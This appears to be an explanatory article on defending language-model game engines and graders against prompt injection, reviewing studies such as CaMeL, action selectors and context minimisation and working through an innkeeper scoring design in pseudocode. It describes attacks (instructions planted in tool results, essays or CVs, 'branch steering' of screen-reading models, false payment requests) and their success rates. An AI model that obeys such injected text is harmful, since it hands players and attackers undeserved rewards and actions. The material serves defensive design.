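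The errors mostly favoured the player. The referees waived 9.26% of the rolls that the rules required but added an unnecessary roll in only 0.08% of routine cases. The exact rates depend heavily on which model wrote the statements. The study did not include players who adjusted their wording after a refusal, but it does show that a player's phrasing of an action can produce the wrong value even in a field that permits only two.

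A translating model would fill in different fields, such as "climb" for the action and "north wall" for the object. The engine would then look up whether climbing the north wall requires a roll. The developer would have to record this for every wall, but the roughness of the bricks would now affect the ruling only if the developer had included it.

Intra, a text adventure by Bicking (2025), is a halfway case. A model first rewrites what the player typed as an attempt, to make the game less "suggestable". If the player writes that two characters get into a disagreement, the rewrite says that the player attempts to provoke one. This works well against players who simply announce a result. But a model then decides whether the attempt succeeds, with a dice roll that it may use or ignore. The program also keeps a reliable record of whether a door is locked, but the model can unlock the door by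 including a certain tag in its reply.

Prompt injection can influence even a model that cannot write text. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev, a model that only chooses from a list of actions and reports a probability for each. They tested indirect injection by planting attacks in the results of earlier actions. Existing attacks led Jev to choose the attacker's action in 1.8% of 510 cases. Attacks adjusted using the probabilities Jev reported succeeded in 18 cases (3.5%).

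That low average may understate the risk for a game. In 468 of the cases, Jev clearly preferred a safe action at the start and the attacker's text was only part of a larger result. The adjusted attacks succeeded in just one of those cases, so the other 17 successes must have come from the remaining 42, a rate of about 40%. A game is more like those 42 cases because a player's sentence is often most of the new text that a translating model receives. This comparison is tentative because Wu and Lim found these patterns after the experiment.

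### The strongest legal entry

Neither study tested its game against hostile players. Drake and Dong used only "good faith" descriptions in their automated tests, and they write that a commercial game would need more thorough handling of hostile input than a fizzle. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action selector immune to prompt injection, but the immunity covers only text that the actions return. They acknowledge that a malicious user can still influence a model through the request itself.

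The safest assumption is therefore that a player can get the model to produce any entry the schema allows. If the checking code works, the worst a player can do is produce the strongest legal entry. In IF:CARGO, that is a set of rules that solves the level, which is what players are supposed to write anyway.

Injection can do more harm in Latent Space because the model also fills in mana costs. The wind scout's mana cost of 0.1 came from the entry, and the prompt lists mana cost among the components that the model can add to a spell. A range check can confirm that 0.1 is allowed, but not that it is fair for this spell. If a player gets the model to combine powerful effects with the lowest permitted mana cost, the spell is still valid. The model could also make this mistake without a player trying to cause it.

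*SpellForger* (Silva, Salum and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the engine calculates each spell's mana cost. BERT, a small language model, reads the player's description and assigns the spell a type, such as fireball or trap, along with values for power, speed, area and colour, each with a maximum. It also selects effects on health, speed, defence and mana. The engine then starts from a base cost for the type and adds a weighted amount for each value and effect. Two spells with the same type, values and effects therefore cost the same, however the players described them.

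The formula still has to be well balanced. Silva and colleagues give a discount for drawbacks, such as a spell that hurts its caster, so players will presumably look for drawbacks that rarely matter. The developer can fix this ordinary game balance problem by changing a weight, without predicting how a model will respond to every possible sentence. The researchers report no test with players.

Limits on individual numbers may not be enough either, because spells in Latent Space can contain other spells that go off on a timer or on impact. If the engine allowed five projectiles per spell and each released five more on impact, the first five impacts would lead to 25 more, even though every number was within its limit. The engine also needs a limit on the whole spell.

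The developer can look for such problems without a model. A program can generate thousands of random legal entries, run them through the engine and report any that are too strong or too cheap. The developer does not have to guess what players will write, and the results remain valid after a switch to another model.

Latent Space does not fully restrict the name field. The model invents a name for each spell and, in sandbox mode, for each new material. The prompt for the next material includes the full definitions of all existing ones, including their names, so text that one player influenced can reach the model again. Arbiter had a similar fault with team names. Code could restrict the names to a few letters or choose them from a list.

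### What players can no longer say

Closed schemas limit honest players too. Four of the 24 people who tested IF:CARGO said the restrictions on instructions were the worst part of the experience. But when Hsu and colleagues asked the testers what would happen without free input, 17 predicted some loss of freedom, achievement or playability. Five thought the game would take less mental effort, and two expected no significant change.

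Early text adventures such as *Zork* rejected any command outside a fixed vocabulary. A translating model accepts far more phrasings, but it doesn't add to what the engine can do. Six people tried Latent Space in a pilot study. Some had difficulty working out what kinds of request it could handle, but the group's median rating for how closely the spells matched their ideas was 4 out of 5.

The translation also works better with some writing styles than others. Drake and Dong had a model describe existing spells in words, then had a model turn the descriptions back into spells. Technical descriptions preserved the original spells much better than imaginative ones did, so players who write technically may get more control over their spells.

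A developer can offer more freedom by making the building blocks smaller. Battle mode combines ready-made abilities, so its surprises come from unusual combinations. The sandbox uses simple rules for how a material interacts with its neighbours, and these produced large patterns that nobody had designed. But smaller blocks also make it harder to find the strongest legal entry in advance. Unexpected results may be part of the fun in a sandbox, but a short list of well-understood actions would be better for a contest with a cash prize.

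Some tasks, such as encouraging the lonely guard in Where Winds Meet, have no suitable translation. A model still has to assess the player's words there, though it could assign labels from a fixed list and have code calculate the score.

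## A scoring design in which code decides, worked through

When a model assigns labels and code adds up the score, the developer still has to choose the labels and decide how many points each is worth. Published security advice helps with both choices, although most of it concerns assistants, which act on behalf of the person typing.

### What a model may do after reading a player's text

If a system uses tools based on a model's output, David C advises treating a successful injection as if it gave the attacker those tools directly. A developer can then describe the possible damage without estimating how often attacks work, by listing everything the model's output can trigger and asking what a stranger could do with the same access.

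Willison and Bista's rule, that a model keeps only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing, shortens that list. A model judge, which the rule seemed to forbid, is workable if the developer applies the rule to each part of the verdict separately. Players may spend their own coins, show items they carry and say whatever they like. A model that has read a player's message can therefore report what the player said. It should not be able to establish that the player has paid, because a player can't pay just by claiming to have paid.

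Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set a stricter standard for agents. Once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Their six patterns include the action selector and Willison's dual-model pattern, which Arbiter partly followed.

In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant plans to read the calendar and then write one email. A hostile calendar entry can change the text of that email but cannot add a second recipient. The pattern does not protect against an injection in the request itself, which is where a player's injection would be.

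Context minimisation does address injected text in the user's request. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to produce a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. The program then removes the customer's message, so the model writing the reply receives only the offers.

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call processes each document and returns a value in a fixed form, and a second step, which can be ordinary code, combines the values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to software that ranks job applicants. One call per CV fills in fields such as years of experience, and the program ranks the results. An applicant can no longer mark down a rival, but malicious CVs "can still boost their ranking".

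They consider this acceptable because an applicant could get the same effect with a very good-looking CV. They make the same argument about product reviews, where someone who injects a perfect rating could have written a glowing review instead. This suggests a useful test for any label, which is how hard it would have been to earn honestly.

### CaMeL: writing the program before the data arrives

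The last pattern, code-then-execute, comes from CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Their paper is the one that pointed out how an attacker could supply a wrong address under the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains their solution with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting:

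1. A privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has a quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The email came from outside, so the address extracted from it also counts as untrusted.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The program may always fetch email, but it may send email only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the user can be asked to approve it.

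An injection in the email can make the quarantined model return a false address, which the policy should catch, but it cannot add a step to the program. Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he approved of its not using more AI to solve the problem. His main worry was that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who see too many approval requests will start agreeing to everything.

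This protection lowers task completion and increases token use. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks and no attacks succeeded, according to its published results. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that with no defence, 83.0% of tasks were completed and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so this comparison combines different experiments. They also report that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL, though the medians in their table give ratios of about 1.8 and 2.2.

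Strict policies account for many of the tasks that CaMeL fails to complete. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the checks on, it blocked the attack in every run that finished but completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model, because the policies made many tasks impossible.

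In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack required a tool call or file access that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Writing the program first is generally enough to stop these attacks, even without the checks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies in teams of agents, using five models. CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of tasks, it also lowered the success rate for ordinary work by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

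CaMeL could add little protection to those two models in this test, because without it GPT-5.5 had resisted all 949 attacks and Fable 5 all but 1.5%. Most of the average improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect record may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and does not show that the model would withstand an adaptive attacker.

The remaining successful attacks all occurred when one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a trusted request. *INFUSE* (2026), however, reports that a CaMeL-style control for agents that use a command line did not measurably reduce attacks. That result covers only the paper's own adaptation, but it shows that following a known pattern does not guarantee that an implementation will be effective.

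A game developer can avoid most of CaMeL's overhead. An assistant needs a model to write its programs because users may ask for anything, and the model has to write them without seeing the data. Every player in a game answers the same question, so the developer can write the program once, with full knowledge of the data formats, and use a model only for the quarantined part.

### An innkeeper with a horse

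In this invented example game, a player has to persuade an innkeeper to lend a horse and needs 60 points out of 100.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Payment made | 40 |
| Letter of introduction shown | 20 |
| Return date named | 30 |
| Courtesy | 10 |

The developer considers three designs:

- In design A, the model reads the rules and the player's message, returns a score and grants the horse.
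- In design B, the model returns a yes or no for each condition, and code adds up the points.
- In design C, code reads the payment and the letter from the game state. The model labels only the return date and the courtesy.

Suppose a player with no money and no letter has found text that controls every model output. Few real attacks work that reliably, but a design that withstands this one will also withstand weaker ones.

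Under design A, the player gets the horse and anything else the model can trigger, including any functions the developer has given the innkeeper for handing out items or changing prices. Under design B, four false labels earn 100 points and the horse, but nothing else. Under design C, the payment and the letter earn nothing, the two labels earn 30 and 10 points, and the player fails with 40.

Design B still improves on some real graders. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) prints a prompt that tells a model to choose one item from each category of a marking scheme and then add up the points itself. Having code do the addition would rule out arithmetic errors and totals that don't match the chosen items. But a student who could influence the choice of items would still get full marks.

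### Design C in pseudocode

```
request_horse(player, message):
    points = 0
    if unused_payment(player, innkeeper):   points += 40
    if has_shown_letter(player, innkeeper): points += 20

    labels = label_message(message)     # model call, no tools
    if not fits_schema(labels):
        labels = {date_named: no, courteous: no}
    if labels.date_named == yes: points += 30
    if labels.courteous == yes:  points += 10

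    passed = (points >= 60)
    log(player, message, labels, points, passed)
    if passed:
        lend_horse(player)
        mark_payment_used(player)
    return narrate(passed, labels)      # model call, no tools
```

The value `player` has to come from the login session. If the model extracted it from the message, a player could write somebody else's name and use that person's payment. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) applies the same rule to office agents. The model proposes an action, and trusted code adds the identity of the caller and the session. A separate program carries out the action only if a policy has approved that exact request, so changing the recipient after approval makes the approval invalid.

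The last line applies context minimisation. The model that writes the innkeeper's reply receives the result and the two labels but not the player's message. The innkeeper can complain about a missing return date, but cannot repeat a sentence that the player planted. This makes the conversation duller, since the innkeeper also can't respond to a good joke. A developer who wants a livelier innkeeper could include the message in that call and accept that some players will post screenshots of the innkeeper saying something ridiculous. Including it would not affect the decision about the horse, which the code has already made.

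The code can also contain mistakes. If the developer forgot to mark payments as used, one payment would count towards any number of loans, and the trick would work every time. Garby and colleagues found a comparable fault in CaMeL's interpreter, where inserting an untrusted value into text made the value count as trusted. But a developer who finds such a fault can correct it and add a test to keep it from returning.

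### Every case in a table

Design C also makes the worst case easy to calculate for other players. Let S be the points a player has from the game state, M the most that the model's labels can add, and T the pass mark. A player who controls the labels gets S + M, so the labels can change the outcome only if

`S < T ≤ S + M`

In this game, M is 40 and T is 60.

| Recorded in the game state | Points from state | Points with both labels | What the labels can change |
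|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40 | Nothing: the player always fails |
| Letter only | 20 | 60 | The player passes if both labels are "yes" |
| Payment only | 40 | 80 | The player passes if the date label is "yes" |
| Payment and letter | 60 | 100 | Nothing: the player always passes |

A player who has paid but written a rude message with no date should fail with 40 points. An injection can raise the player's score to 80, which is a pass.

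The second row may surprise the developer, because a player with the letter who has paid nothing can reach exactly 60 and ride away. This may be intended, because an honest player with a letter, a date and good manners gets the same 60 points. If everyone is supposed to pay, the developer can make payment a separate requirement. Raising the pass mark to 70 would also exclude players who have the letter but haven't paid, but players with both would then need at least a courteous message.

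The four possible states and four combinations of labels give 16 cases, seven of which pass. The developer can check all 16 before release without calling a model.

### Adding up labels does not make them true

In design C, the code adds 30 points when the date label is "yes", even if the message contains no date. Moving the arithmetic into code stops the model from setting the total directly, but the total is still only as reliable as the labels.

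The same limit appears in more elaborate systems. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. One model writes a plan with every branch in advance, a second looks at the screen and supplies observations for yes-or-no checks, and code chooses the branch. An attacker cannot add a branch, but can mislead the second model about what is on the screen so that the code chooses a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". Peters-Gill and colleagues do not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, which covers only which branches exist. Ma and Schmid also say that their policy can allow an action the user did not want.

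Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, let through two attacks in 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. In such an attack, the user has already told the agent to act on the data, so the attacker does not have to turn data into an instruction. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the "semantic limit" of defences that track where information comes from.

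Randori could act on the file only because its programs can mark an untrusted value as acceptable for a trusted purpose, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks (62.5% instead of 75% with one of the models, Qwen3.7-plus). Design C makes a similar choice by letting two untrusted labels count for up to 40 points. If it accepted no untrusted values, nothing the player says to the innkeeper would matter.

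How much a false label matters depends on what the player avoided by getting it. A player who has paid and injects a "yes" for the date and the courtesy avoids only one sentence, since a line such as "I'll bring her back on Friday, thank you" would have earned both. A false "yes" for payment, as in design B, saves the player the price of the horse. Conditions that require the player to give something up therefore belong in the game state, and a model can label the ones that take almost no effort to meet.

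An exception is a puzzle in which players must discover the condition. If they are supposed to work out from hints that the innkeeper worries about getting the horse back, a false date label lets them skip the puzzle, even though the sentence itself would have been easy to write.

The wording of a label also matters. A model can tell whether a message names a return date by reading the message, but it could answer whether the player will return the horse only by believing the player. If the return matters, the developer can take a deposit or have the code remove the horse from the player's stable on the promised day.

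### Taking away the remaining labels

The innkeeper's conversation could include a calendar where the player picks the return date, and code would check that the date falls within, say, the next two weeks. This leaves courtesy as the only label, and M falls from 40 to 10. There are now eight possible states, and the label can decide the outcome in only one of them, where the player has the letter and a date but has not paid.

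If the developer wants to keep the date in the message, the model can copy it out and code can check that the same characters appear in the message. This would catch a date the model made up, but not a player who mentions next Friday only as the day of a wedding, so the label would still depend partly on how the model interprets the message.

Removing courtesy too makes the result fully independent of the model. The code decides from the game state and the model only narrates the decision, so no message can win the horse, however well an injection works on the innkeeper.

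Other applications can get the same independence in different ways. A quiz can compare an answer with a list of accepted answers, but it will reject correct answers that nobody thought to list. A programming exercise can run the submitted program on prepared inputs and compare the outputs. The program is also untrusted, so the developer should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with minimal permissions.

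*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) notes that automatic grading of code mostly tests whether programs work and gives no partial credit based on a marking scheme. A student with a sound method may fail every test because of one misplaced symbol. A developer could use tests for most of the marks and let a model award a few for method, few enough that a program that does nothing useful would still fail if it received all of them.

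### When only a reader can judge

For some tasks, no variable or test can supply the answer. An essay's style, the strength of an argument and the kindness of a player's advice can only be judged by a person or model reading the text. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that, with a simple, unprotected grading prompt, a single planted instruction raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and one essay's score by 16.

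Splitting the essay grade into labels, such as whether the essay states a thesis or answers an objection, makes the verdict easier to inspect. But the model assigns every label by reading text that may contain an attack. The labels are also hard to earn honestly, because they represent the skill the exam is meant to measure. The developer can no longer rule out an undeserved pass, but can limit its consequences.

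A cap on rewards lets the operator calculate the largest possible loss. If tasks judged by a model award at most 50 coins a day per account, an attacker using 200 accounts can collect at most 10,000 coins a day until someone notices. The cap should apply to all such tasks together, or an attacker will move from one to the next. For a cash prize, the operator can limit the risk by holding the payment until a person has read the winning entry.

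Allowing one judgement per player stops people from repeating an attempt until it works. This matters even without an injection, because a model can give different labels to the same text. Suppose it labels a certain rude message as courteous 30% of the time. A player who can send the message five times has an 83% chance of at least one "yes". The program can save the first verdict and return it whenever the player resubmits the same text, but a small change in wording would get around that. A limit of one judgement is safer where the reward is large, though honest players then need a chance to revise their text before submitting.

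Logs should contain the player's text, the model's complete output, the relevant game state and the final result. A developer could look for attacks on the innkeeper by searching for messages that the model labelled as naming a date but that contain no number, weekday or month. The model's written comments are useful too, but they may not explain its score. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* describes a case in which an instructor's ordinary edit caused a conflict, and the score stopped following the marking scheme while the written comments still followed it. A mismatch between score and comments is a good reason for a person to review the case.

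Players should be able to appeal to a person, who can correct a wrong refusal. Appeals won't reveal undeserved passes, because nobody complains about those, so the developer also needs someone to read a random sample of passes and every pass that leads to a large reward. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, so giving reviewers a short list of important cases is better than asking them to confirm every verdict. The reviewer should read the player's original text first, since a summary from the same model could repeat whatever misled the model.
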